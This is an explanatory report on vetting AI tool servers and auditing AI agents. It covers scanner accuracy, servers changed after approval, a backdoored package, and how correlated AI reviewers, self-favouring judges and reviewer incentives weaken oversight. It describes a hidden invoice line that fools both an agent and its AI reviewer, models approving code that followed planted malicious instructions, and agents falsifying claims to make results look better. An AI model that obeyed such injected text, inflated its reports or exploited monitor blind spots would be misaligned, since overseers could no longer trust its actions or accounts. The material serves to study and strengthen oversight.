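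In the registry's launch post, Model Context Protocol (2025) described a system in which users flag bad servers after they are listed and the maintainers then block them. A removed server's entry is marked "deleted", but its data normally remain available, and other catalogues that copied the entry decide for themselves whether to drop it. Many will have copied it, since An and colleagues found that 91% of the servers on one catalogue, PulseMCP, also appeared on another, MCP Store. Makers also copy each other's code. A single template accounted for 537 nearly identical servers, so a flaw in that template would appear in hundreds of servers under different names.

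There is a reasonable case for this limited vetting. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the registry is meant to supply data to other catalogues, that applications should not use it directly, and that security scanning is left to others. Antanavicius, who works on the registry, told Socket that scanning source code and countering poisoned function descriptions would have to wait for later versions. A small group of volunteers could hardly inspect every submission, and a superficial inspection might mislead people more than none. But users are protected only if someone downstream does the scanning.

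Anthropic's directory requires more of software makers. Their software may collect only the data from the user's context that it needs to do its job, and it may not collect extraneous conversation data, even for logging. It also may not help users get around Claude's safeguards. An outsider can check some of this by looking at what data a function requests, but that doesn't show whether the operator of a remote server keeps the conversations, because those logs are on the operator's machines.

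Stacklok, a software company with its own registry, combines automated checks, which it repeats regularly, with manual review of things like documentation quality. It separates "Verified" entries from "Experimental/Community" ones. Its minimum requirements cover a project's number of maintainers and its stars, which are users' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub. These requirements rest on the assumption that popular projects are safer, which the evidence so far does not support.

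### How often the scanners are right

An and colleagues ran eight scanners on the 37,288 servers they could start. They found that 96.89% of the servers were flagged by at least one scanner and none by all eight. Individual scanners reported risks in 0.54% to 80.04% of the servers they analysed, so a company's estimate of the danger from tool servers would depend largely on which scanner it used.

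To check which alerts were right, two researchers separately examined the alerts on 100 flagged servers, and a third settled their disagreements. They accepted an alert only if they found evidence of vulnerable behaviour or of an unsafe route for outside input. To measure how often the scanners missed vulnerabilities, the team used 38 servers that contained one of ten publicly documented vulnerabilities. There were nine scanner settings, because one scanner, A.I.G, has two modes.

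| Scanner | Servers flagged | Alerts judged right | Known vulnerable servers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPScan | 80.0% | 56 of 123 (46%) | 26 of 35 (74%) |
| A.I.G, reading code | 43.3% | 49 of 86 (57%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Agent-Scan | 45.9% | 22 of 78 (28%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| MCP-Scanner | 26.5% | 17 of 69 (25%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| mcp-armor | 40.6% | 12 of 59 (20%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| A.I.G, running the server | 61.0% | 13 of 125 (10%) | 2 of 34 (6%) |
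| nova-proximity | 8.8% | 19 of 36 (53%) | 0 of 4 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 0.5% | 57 of 77 (74%) | 0 of 26 |
| mcp-gateway | 2.6% | 31 of 32 (97%) | 0 of 35 |

If each setting counts equally, 46% of alerts were right and the scanners caught 24% of the known vulnerable servers.

The scanner in the last row, mcp-gateway, missed all 35 of the vulnerable servers it analysed. Yet a registry operator who chose a scanner by the accuracy of its alerts would have picked it, because nearly every alert was right. Server makers would have little to complain about, and the operator would waste hardly any time on false alarms.

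MCPScan did best on misses, but it flagged 80% of everything. A program that flagged servers at random at that rate would be expected to catch 28 of the 35, which is slightly more than MCPScan's 26. (The comparison is unfair to MCPScan if an alert had to identify the right vulnerability to count as a catch.)

The scanners barely agreed on which servers to flag. For each pair of scanners, An and colleagues divided the number of servers both flagged by the number at least one flagged. This share averaged 15.66%, but fell to between 3% and 6% for specific types of risk, such as leaked data.

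Most of the false alarms seem to come from treating a capability as a fault. Some scanners reported leaked credentials because a function had an input called "token", although it was only an empty field for the user to fill in. Some scanners also call functions and ask a language model to interpret the results, and the model sometimes treated a test attack as evidence of risk even when the attack failed.

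The individual rows are uncertain. The study included only 38 vulnerable servers, and zero out of four is very weak evidence about nova-proximity. The researchers used Qwen3-235B for every scanner that needs a language model, so some scanners might do better with a stronger model. The study also leaves out servers that would not start, which may well include many that handle real accounts.

In a much smaller audit, *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran Cisco's MCP-Scanner on 33 servers with 433 functions in total. The scanner raised 27 alerts, of which he judged six (22%) to be genuine. This is close to the 25% that An and colleagues found for the same scanner.

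Eight of the alerts he rejected were for hidden instructions to the model, but all eight descriptions only told it which function to call first. The scanner flagged one server for script injection because its description mentioned script tags, in a sentence explaining that the function removes them. It flagged another that returned "project details including name" because it misclassified the project's name as personal data.

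Cankurt worked alone, and he lists one of the six genuine alerts, about a database function, as a false positive elsewhere in his write-up. Counting it as false raises the share of false alarms only from 78% to 81%. More importantly, the audit did not look for faults in the 23 servers that drew no alert from this scanner, so it doesn't measure how many faults the scanner missed.

Ten of the rejected alerts concerned functions doing what they were built to do, such as a browser tool that takes screenshots and runs scripts. Cankurt counts these as false alarms, which is reasonable for a registry because the tools have no hidden fault. But a company about to connect one of these tools to an agent with access to payroll data would want to know about the alert.

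Telling careless makers from malicious ones is harder still. *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), from the malware-analysis service VirusTotal, describes using a language model to look for signs of deliberate harm. The model marked 1,408 projects, nearly 8%, as likely malicious. A manual check of some of them found demonstrations by security researchers and tiny beginners' projects that lacked basic protections. The model had treated such holes as too serious to be accidental. A registry that removes malware but keeps vulnerable servers has to distinguish malice from carelessness to decide what stays listed, and the model did this poorly.

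### Stars and verification badges

Few users run scanners. Users instead look at a server's number of stars, or for a badge next to its name. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, from the security vendor Trend Micro, tested whether either is a useful guide. The researchers matched the results of an earlier security analysis of 9,695 servers with data from GitHub and three server directories, collected between November 2025 and March 2026. They counted 2,259 affected servers, or 23% of the total, with 4,982 issues between them. This count excludes servers whose only problem was that they did not check who was calling.

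Verified servers had nearly as many issues on average as unverified ones. Popularity made little difference either. An and colleagues, who measured popularity by stars, found that scanners flagged between 96% and 99% of servers at every level.

This is weaker evidence against badges than it sounds. Trend Micro sells protection for AI systems, so it gains if customers distrust free signals. It gives the averages for verified and unverified servers only in a chart. The issues also come from an automated analysis with random manual checks, and false alarms can hide a real difference. If verified servers had an average of 0.1 real faults each and unverified ones 0.2, and the analysis added 0.4 false alarms per server to both, the averages would be 0.5 and 0.6. Those look similar, even though verified servers would have half as many real faults. This problem is worse in An and colleagues' comparison,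 because their scanners flagged nearly everything.

Still, there is little reason to expect a badge to predict security when the badge often certifies something else. According to TrendAI, directories verify servers in various ways, from inspecting the code to confirming who owns the server or counting its stars and visitors. Users may not notice the difference. At least 14 of the 20 participants in Song and colleagues' study indicated that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances could make them more trusting and less vigilant. (Economists have studied a similar problem with trust seals on websites.)

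### Why most flags can be wrong even with a good scanner

The scanners in the Fudan study made many errors. But even a far better scanner would produce mostly false alarms if harmful servers are rare, as an invented example illustrates.

A registry holds 10,000 servers, of which 200, or 2%, are harmful. Its scanner catches 90% of the harmful servers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 180 harmful servers and 980 sound ones, so only 15.5% of its 1,160 flags are correct. The 20 harmful servers it misses go into the catalogue along with 8,820 sound ones.

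A flag raises the chance that a server is harmful from 2% to 15.5%, which justifies a closer look but not a public accusation. A pass lowers the chance from 2% to 0.23%, or about 1 in 440. That may be low enough for a server that provides weather forecasts, but it is far too high for one that can empty the company's bank account, so the company should do its own review of that server.

Adding a second scanner reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are unrelated.

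| The registry flags a server if | Harmful servers flagged | Harmful servers missed | Sound servers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the single scanner does | 180 | 20 | 980 | 15.5% |
| either of two scanners does | 198 | 2 | 1,862 | 9.6% |
| both scanners do | 162 | 38 | 98 | 62.3% |

A registry with enough staff would choose the middle row and read through 2,060 flags. A registry with two volunteers will be tempted to choose the bottom row, which cuts the flags to 260 but nearly doubles the misses. Real scanners also miss some of the same problems, especially if they rely on the same language model, so a second scanner adds less than the table suggests.

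The Fudan results are an example of the middle row with real scanners. A company that rejects every server flagged by at least one of the eight scanners will reject 97% of all servers.

### What happened when researchers planted faults

Scanner studies start from faults that somebody has already found. Researchers can avoid this limitation by submitting products with known faults for review and counting how many pass. The largest such test in a related field predates tool servers and covered add-ons for voice assistants, which Amazon calls skills and Google calls actions.

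For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues spent 15 months submitting add-ons to Amazon and Google that deliberately broke the companies' rules on content and privacy. Amazon certified all 234 add-ons submitted to it, and Google certified 148 of 381, or 39%. One of the add-ons Amazon certified broke its rule against explaining how to make dangerous materials. The researchers removed the offending content once an add-on had passed and deleted any data it had collected.

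VPA Sec Lab's *Experiment Results*, the team's supplement, records that Amazon's reviewers passed 193 of the rule-breaking skills at the first attempt and rejected 41. The reviewers cited privacy policy violations in 32 of the rejections and user-interface problems in the other nine, and told the researchers which policy they had broken. All 41 passed on resubmission, so a rejection would have stopped only a developer who gave up.

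Google's result suggests that weak vetting was a choice rather than a technical necessity, since both companies were reviewing similar products. This fits what the researchers found in the live stores, where 31 of the 755 Amazon skills for children they tried (4%) broke the rules, compared with one of the 114 comparable Google actions.

After seeing the results, Amazon said it had added further checks, and Google said it would keep improving its processes, so the pass rates describe those platforms in 2020, not today. The planted faults were mostly in an add-on's responses and questions rather than in its code. The study is relevant to tool servers mainly because the technical setup is so similar. An add-on's code ran on its developer's own server, where reviewers could not see it, so they had to judge the add-on by its answers.

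The nearest comparable evidence for tool servers comes from a test of one server. In 2025, Song and colleagues built a server that simulated malicious behaviour and submitted it to three popular listing sites, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. All three accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

The researchers had stated in the documentation that the server simulated an attack, but nobody at any of the three sites seems to have acted on this, which suggests that no one was reading the documentation. The test doesn't measure how often real malware gets through, because it used only one server, which for ethical reasons contained no working harmful function. A scanner that checked only what the code did could correctly have found nothing dangerous, so the label was not clearly a false pass.

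The same researchers then tested whether users would catch malicious servers that had got into a catalogue. They asked the 20 volunteers, who had not yet been told that any servers were malicious, to pick servers from the mock catalogue for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen (75%) chose at least one of the four malicious servers. Participants picked about three servers each, and picking three of the 13 at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time. The volunteers therefore did about as well as chance, so catalogue operators cannot rely on users to catch the malicious servers that vetting misses.

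### When a server changes after approval

An approval applies only to the version of the software the reviewer saw. Many users start their tool servers with a command that fetches the program again each time, so a change by the maker, or by someone who has stolen the maker's password, can reach them at the next start. The operator of a remote server can change its software at any time, without the user downloading anything. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a maker wins trust with a harmless server and then turns it against its users. *Exposed by Design* notes that the research that formally described this attack did not measure it on a large scale, so it is hard to say how common it is.

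Voice assistants had the same weakness. When Cheng and colleagues ran their tests, both Amazon and Google let developers change an add-on's code after certification without another review.

*The State of MCP Registries*, by the security vendor SafeDep, links to the company's report on LiteLLM, a package that programs use to call language models. The copies of version 1.107.0 on PyPI, the main public host for Python software, installed a credential stealer and a backdoor that lets an attacker run commands. Both started every time Python did. LiteLLM is not a tool server, but a tool server that used it and updated it automatically would have installed the harmful version.

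The harmful code was not in the project's public source on GitHub, so even a careful reviewer of that source would not have found it. The official registry leaves security scanning to package hosts such as PyPI.

The usual defence is version pinning. The customer specifies the exact version that the reviewer approved, ideally with a hash, a short code calculated from the files. If anyone alters the files, the hash changes. VirusTotal recommends both pinning and hashes for tool servers. A company that had pinned an earlier, clean version of LiteLLM would not have received the compromised one until it chose to update. Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions and decide when to update. A pinned server may also load other packages that are not pinned.

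Customers cannot pin a remote server's software, because they never hold the files. The official Model Context Protocol registry does not solve this problem. It requires publishers to issue a new version number to change any details of a published version. But for a remote server those details are mostly an address, and the operator can replace the software behind it without changing the entry.

A customer can at least save the approved list of functions and compare it with the current one at each connection. One of the scanners Cankurt used does this, and it reported 33 changes on his 33 servers. Most of the changes were harmless, and people who see that many harmless warnings will soon stop reading them. The comparison also covers only names, descriptions and inputs, so it can miss a change in what a server does with data, such as the payment server's operator starting to keep a copy of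 every bank detail.

The remaining option is to repeat the review. *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) recommends recertifying an add-on whenever its developer changes either the part users see or the code behind it. The survey acknowledges that this would slow certification and that platforms would need access to the code on the developer's server. Developers who consider that code a trade secret are unlikely to share it willingly.

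For servers with public code, vetting is limited much more by reviewers' time than by computing time. *VIPER-MCP* averaged about 15 minutes per server, so checking 10,000 servers would take some 2,600 machine-hours, or roughly a day on 100 machines. In the invented example, one full-time reviewer spending half an hour on each of the registry's 1,160 flags would need more than 14 weeks, and many of the servers would have changed again by then.

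## When the reviewer is itself an AI

Reviewers of agents face the same shortage of reading time. Suppose the testing firm runs the procurement agent 1,000 times and each run leaves 20 pages of records. At two minutes a page, one person would need 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work, to read them all. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass-or-fail score cannot replace the records. Reviewers therefore give much of the reading to language models, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

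An AI reviewer saves time but may share the agent's weaknesses. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden line stating that the accounts department has already confirmed the supplier's new bank details. The agent accepts this without checking and pays. The AI reviewer then reads the same line in the record of the run, and if it uses the same model as the agent, it may well accept it too.

### How shared mistakes weaken a second check

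Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model of this problem from reliability engineering. Let p_A be the chance that the agent misses a fault, such as a forged invoice, and p_B the chance that the reviewer misses it. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 if they are unrelated and, for two equally accurate parties, 1 if they always miss the same faults. Then:

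P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

The first term is the chance that both miss a fault if their misses are unrelated, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. If each misses 10% of faults, the square root is 0.09. The share of faults that both miss is then 1% when ρ = 0, and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, when ρ = 0.5.

The agent would pay 100 out of 1,000 forged invoices. A reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the agent's would catch 90 of those 100, while a reviewer whose misses are correlated with the agent's would catch only 45. Yet both reviewers miss 10% of all forgeries, so a firm that tested them separately from the agent would think they were equally good.

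Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If every pair among *n* reviewers has correlation ρ, they carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, nine reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander take a realistic value of ρ from research on AI judges, which are language models that score other models' output. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander round this to two and solve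 2 = 9/(1 + 8ρ) to get a ρ of about 0.44.

Agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Ambiguous sentences explain only a little of this. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap in a panel of ten openly available models, which was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

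None of these judges was auditing an agent, so 0.44 is a rough guide at best. It also doesn't show how much a third or a ninth reviewer would add. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that some faults escape every reviewer that shares certain components with the agent. With ρ at 0.44 and a 10% miss rate, 4.6% of faults would escape however many reviewers looked. But Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, showed that another explanation fits the same data. If faults instead differ in how hard they are to detect, the figures for one and two reviewers stay the same, but only 0.94% of faults escape nine. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and now treat 4.6% as an upper limit. Distinguishing the two explanations requires tests with three or more reviewers.

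### Three grades of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every audit of an agent report three grades, each from 0 to 3, covering who controls the reviewer, which components it shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence without being detected.

| Grade | Who controls the reviewer | What it shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
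| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the log's provider, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents a record before anyone signs it |
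| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No model or other learned component | Someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced the record |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because one weak point is enough to get an undeserved pass. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for control, but the audit gets 0 if the auditor uses the agent's own model to review the agent's own account of events. If a developer won't disclose an agent's components, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. A named person must issue the opinion, no matter how much of the reading an AI did.

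Ghanem and Al-Bander's own example is similar to the procurement agent, and the grades are easy to apply to it. If the agent writes a monthly statement that all its payments were in order, the grades are 0, 0 and 0.

Suppose instead that another team at the developer rechecks the payments with a second agent, which runs on the same model and reads the provider's ordinary logs. The grades are now 1, 0 and 1, so the audit still gets 0. The hidden line in the invoice may deceive both agents, and an employee with access to the logs could delete a payment without the team noticing.

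An outside firm could do better by using another vendor's model, a fixed program that compares each order, invoice and delivery note, and records that nobody can alter unnoticed. If secure hardware produced those records, the three grades would be 2, 3 and 3, and the audit would get 2 overall. It could get 3 only if someone other than the developer appointed and paid the firm. An outside firm that ran an AI reader on the agent's own model would get 0, even though its contract and invoice would make it look just as independent.

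### Assumed percentages and conceded objections

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that, of the faults the agent missed, the internal team would find and report 5.9% of those that show up in ordinary logs and none of the rest. The outside firm would find and report at least 77.3% of the missed faults of every kind in their analysis. They calculated these percentages from assumed values, not measurements.

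The 5.9%, for example, depends on two assumptions. One is that 90% of the second agent's misses come from weaknesses it shares with the first, so it catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed. The other is that the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent finds, which gives 5.9%. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The outside firm's 77.3% drops to 45.8% if its fixed program helps only with the faults it was written to find.

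The authors also concede several objections to the grades. The same level may not mean the same thing on different scales. Audits are ranked by their lowest grade, so an internal team with a different model and the strongest evidence, graded 1, 3 and 3, ranks below an outside firm graded 2, 2 and 2. Yet in the authors' model the internal team finds 51.6% of the hardest faults and the firm 45.8%. Multiplying the three grades predicts the model's results slightly better than taking the lowest. The authors keep the lowest-grade rule because it shows which part of the audit is weakest, and because averaging, the obvious alternative, gives far too much credit to audits with one serious weakness.

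Their model also leaves out false alarms, so more auditing always looks better. It omits whatever the human team would find on its own and assumes that developers describe their components truthfully. A buyer can still use the three grades as questions for a reviewer, but should not base a decision on the percentages.

### Whether models favour their own work

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent might also be lenient towards the agent. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that the better a model recognises its own text, the more strongly it prefers that text. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies of this kind did not separate favouritism from quality, so a strong model that preferred its own answers to a much weaker model's may have been right.

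In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action presented either in a user's message in a new conversation or as something the model itself had just done. Across ten models, ratings tended to be more favourable when the action was presented as the model's own. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that had followed a planted malicious instruction when the code was presented this way. In another, the chance that a working piece of code got a higher rating than a broken one fell from 99% to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

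Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. Where the action appeared in the conversation mattered, and the effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. A developer who tests such a self-check on prepared examples will therefore tend to overestimate how well it works. The developer can easily address the problem by running the check in a new conversation. The procurement agent shouldn't approve a payment in the same conversation where it prepared that payment.

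There is less evidence that AI judges are lenient towards other models in their own family. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how agents use tools, used one judge from the Qwen family and one from the GLM family. The Qwen judge scored Qwen models 5.99 percentage points lower than the GLM judge did, and other models 6.16 points lower. This is only one pair of judges, but it suggests that a firm with a separate AI reader should worry more about shared blind spots than about favouritism.

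### AI reviewers tested on planted faults

Ghanem and Al-Bander call for an experiment that would plant faults in agents and count how many each kind of reviewer finds. In 2026, two other teams ran similar experiments on the records of research agents and got very different results.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), by researchers at Yale and IBM, tested AI judges on records and reports from agents that search for information and write up the findings. The researchers planted one fault in each record or report, such as a misread search result, and two people checked every edit. The judges then scored the original and faulty versions separately. Even the best judge gave the faulty version a lower score for only 45.7% of faults in reasoning, 54.5% of faults in tool use and 47.5% of faults in final reports. The remaining cases include ties, so rates below 50% don't mean the judge did worse than chance.

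Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, reported much better results for an AI auditor that checked their own research agent. They took 50 claims from the agent's account of its work, falsified 25 to make the results look better, and asked the auditor to find the false ones. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. An auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the agent's full records and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the records the auditor must have missed most of the false claims.

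Queen and colleagues' auditor used a newer model than the judges at Yale and IBM, and its task was very different. It was looking specifically for false claims and could check each one against the files, while the judges gave general marks for quality. A testing firm should therefore ask its AI reader something like "did any payment go to an account that differs from the supplier file?" rather than "how well did the agent do?"

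How the records were organised mattered too. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other agents, whose records were less orderly, and the auditors did worse. In one case, all three auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning about reused data, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had an AI auditor and the agent's full records, and found an average of 3.50. The groups were tiny, the researchers were testing their own product, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the extra records. Of the 33 findings from the assisted group, 19 matched no planted error. Some of those may have been real, unplanted errors, and others false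 alarms.

### A different model, fixed rules, human checks and sealed records

The most obvious remedy is to use a reader from a different model family, but the measured benefit is small. Kohli found an average error correlation of about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a much bigger gap. At a 10% miss rate, their values work out to 0.68 for another version in the same family and 0.43 for a model from a different family. Their higher value also covers shared tools and safeguards, which Kohli's test did not involve. A hidden instruction crafted for one model may still fail on another. A different family is worth choosing if it costs nothing extra, but it doesn't make the reader independent.

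Fixed rules make different mistakes from language models. A short program can compare the account number in every payment with the supplier file, and the wording of an invoice cannot affect the result. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test of AI judges, includes a case where a fixed check would have helped. An agent failed to create a required file. The judge looked for the file and stated that it was missing, but the recorded verdict was a pass.

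Rules work well when someone can specify the right answer in advance. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to compare an agent's tool calls with a known correct sequence, and the program's results matched people's judgments on 92.7% of the points they checked. When six AI judges scored the hardest tasks without the correct sequence, their scores matched the program's only 77% to 82% of the time, regardless of the judge's size.

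Rules do badly when they must recognise behaviour that can take many forms. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. An agent might receive 5 for 2 × 3 and carry on with 6 without comment. In such cases, a rule that looked for repeated calculations recorded no check, although the agent had avoided the error. Such labels agreed poorly with human review, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

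A rule can also share a weakness with the agent if both rely on the same data. If the agent has edited the supplier file to match a forged invoice, a program that checks the invoice against that file will find nothing wrong. The program needs a separate copy of the file that the agent cannot change.

People can measure how good the AI reader is by rechecking its work, but they need to read records it cleared as well as records it flagged. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used an AI program to search agent records for certain behaviour, then had people check a sample of the records it flagged. Like Cankurt's audit of tool servers, this measures false alarms but not misses.

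Suppose the AI reader flags 100 of the procurement agent's 1,000 runs and clears 900. If staff read 100 of the cleared runs, chosen at random, and find no faults, up to about 25 of the 900 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. Reading that sample would take 67 hours at the earlier pace. The estimate also assumes that staff notice every fault in the runs they read, and the unassisted group in Queen and colleagues' experiment fell far short of that. The firm can test its staff and its AI reader together by slipping runs with planted faults in among the real ones.

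All these checks depend on accurate records, and tamper-evident records let a reviewer detect later changes. For the procurement agent, the payment server could sign a record of each call, and a logging program could combine the hashes of all the records into a single code and send it to an outside witness every hour. If an employee later deletes the record of an embarrassing payment, the code recalculated from the log will no longer match the witness's copy. This doesn't stop someone from inventing a record before the server signs it. To prevent that, the agent would have to run on secure hardware that certifies which software produced the record, and even then the software could have behaved badly.

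A record can also be authentic but misleading. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that checked 3,413 web addresses and found 74 pages cut off at exactly the maximum size its program could read. A hash of such a page would be valid but cover only the part the program had read. They therefore want each record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

Records should also identify who took each action. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents in an airline customer service test. The scoring program replayed the correct actions to work out each agent's mark, and in 68% of the records the software added those actions to the agent's own list. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. Sealing those records would have preserved the mistake.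 An AI reader that finds "account number checked" in the procurement agent's log needs to know whether the agent or the test software made that check.

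## What economic theory predicts about reviewers

A reviewer with good tools and reliable records may still do a poor job if a poor job pays better. Suppose that a week before release, the testing firm finds that the procurement agent pays forged invoices whenever the email seems to come from the finance director. The firm can report this fault, or pass the agent without mentioning it. We can use economic theory to work out which choice costs the firm more, but not to predict whether a particular firm will be honest.

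### Reporting a fault or hiding it

If the firm reports the fault, the developer may give its future work to someone else. Let V be the value of that work and r the probability of losing it. If the firm hides the fault, someone may find out, and the firm then pays a penalty L in damages, fines and lost business. Let d be the probability of that. On average, reporting costs rV and hiding costs dL, so hiding pays when

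rV > dL

In an invented example, a firm that reports a fault has a 60% chance of losing future work worth $500,000, so reporting costs it $300,000 on average. The penalty for hiding the fault is $2 million, but the chance of discovery is 5%, so hiding it costs $100,000 on average. The firm is $200,000 better off if it keeps quiet. If the chance of discovery were 20%, hiding the fault would cost $400,000 and the firm would do better to report it. The two options cost the same when the chance of discovery is 15%.

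A heavier penalty could deter a reviewer as well as better detection could, but only up to the amount the reviewer can pay. At a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $6 million. A small testing firm with $2 million in assets would go bankrupt long before that, so the extra $4 million would not deter it.

The model leaves out the many people who would report the fault even at a loss. If concealment troubled the firm's owner as much as losing $250,000, reporting would be the better choice in the first example. But the firm can conceal a fault in milder ways than saying nothing. It can call the fault minor, mention it in an appendix, or define the scope of the test to exclude emails from directors. These methods are easier on the conscience, and they are harder to prove, which lowers d.

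### Why a reviewer might not look very hard

A review can also fail when the reviewer is honest. Suppose a firm reports every fault it finds and must decide whether to test an agent for another week. The extra week would cost the firm $20,000 and raise its chance of finding a serious fault, if the agent has one, from 50% to 80%. If one agent in ten has such a fault, then in 3% of reviews the extra week would catch one that the firm would otherwise have missed.

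In the more favourable case, outsiders discover 20% of misses and penalise an honest miss as heavily as a lie. Finding a fault then saves the firm $400,000 in expected penalties and costs it $300,000 in expected lost work, a net gain of $100,000. Since the week reveals a fault in 3% of reviews, it is worth $3,000 to the firm, far less than it costs. If an undetected fault would cost the agent's customers $5 million, the same week is worth $150,000 to them.

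With a 5% chance of discovery, the firm would be better off skipping the extra week even if it were free, because each fault it found would cost it more than a fault it missed. Outsiders usually penalise an honest miss less than a lie, since they can rarely prove that a reviewer should have looked harder, so the incentive to search is even weaker than calculated here.

### Choosing among honest reviewers

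A developer can get a false pass even when every reviewer is honest and works hard. Suppose a faulty agent goes to four reviewers, each of whom wrongly passes such an agent 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four catch the fault is 0.8^4, or 41%. The developer therefore has a 59% chance of at least one pass, and if it can keep the failures confidential, customers see only the passes.

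A pass is weaker evidence that an agent is sound when developers can try several reviewers. Suppose half of all agents are faulty and reviewers always pass the sound ones. If each agent goes to one assigned reviewer, 17% of the approved agents are faulty. If developers can try up to four reviewers, the figure rises to 37%, even though each reviewer is just as accurate.

Shared blind spots reduce the value of a second check, and also of shopping among reviewers. If all four reviewers miss exactly the same faults, a developer that fails once gains nothing by trying again, so its overall chance of passing stays at 20%.

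Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) studied this problem in credit ratings, which grade bonds and similar investments by their risk of default. In their theory, rating agencies truthfully report what they know, but the seller of an investment can shop for a good rating, and some investors are naive about this. Sellers have more opportunity to shop when the agencies' information is noisier, as Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) summarise the result in *The Credit Ratings Game*. For example, if each of the four reviewers had a false pass rate of 5% instead of 20%, shopping would raise the developer's chance of a pass by about 14 percentage points, from 5% to 19%. At 20%, it raises the chance by 39 points. Shopping should therefore be most worthwhile for products that are hard to test, such as agents.

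A seller that can hide a failure may start with the strictest certifier and work its way down, according to work by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole that Bolton and colleagues cite. A customer who sees a certificate from a moderately strict certifier then can't tell whether stricter ones have already rejected the product. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies pay for verification but not choose the verifier.

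### Competing agencies and trusting buyers

In Bolton and colleagues' model, rating agencies can lie. An investment is good or bad with equal probability, and an agency receives an imperfect signal about which it is. The agency proposes a rating, and the seller sees it before deciding whether to pay to have it published. No seller pays for a bad rating, so an agency earns money only from good ones.

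Some investors are sophisticated and understand these incentives. The others are trusting, so they take a published rating at face value and infer nothing from a missing one. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors learn whether the agency lied. If it did, they ignore all its later ratings.

In this model, an agency with a bad signal lies whenever its fee is larger than the reputation it can expect to lose. This is the inequality above with r equal to 1, because an agency that truthfully gives a bad rating always loses its fee. The more trusting investors there are, the more an inflated rating is worth to the seller and the more the agency can charge for it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect ratings to be most inflated in boom times, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose lies. Better rating methods could encourage or discourage lying, because they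 increase the reward for it by making a good rating more valuable, but also make a lie more likely to be discovered.

Competition doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Two truthful agencies produce less total benefit than one, because the seller has more chances to publish only the flattering rating. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012 also reports that competition can reduce efficiency. Lying does more damage than shopping for ratings, though. Two truthful agencies are still better than one lying agency, and having one or two lying agencies is worse than having none.

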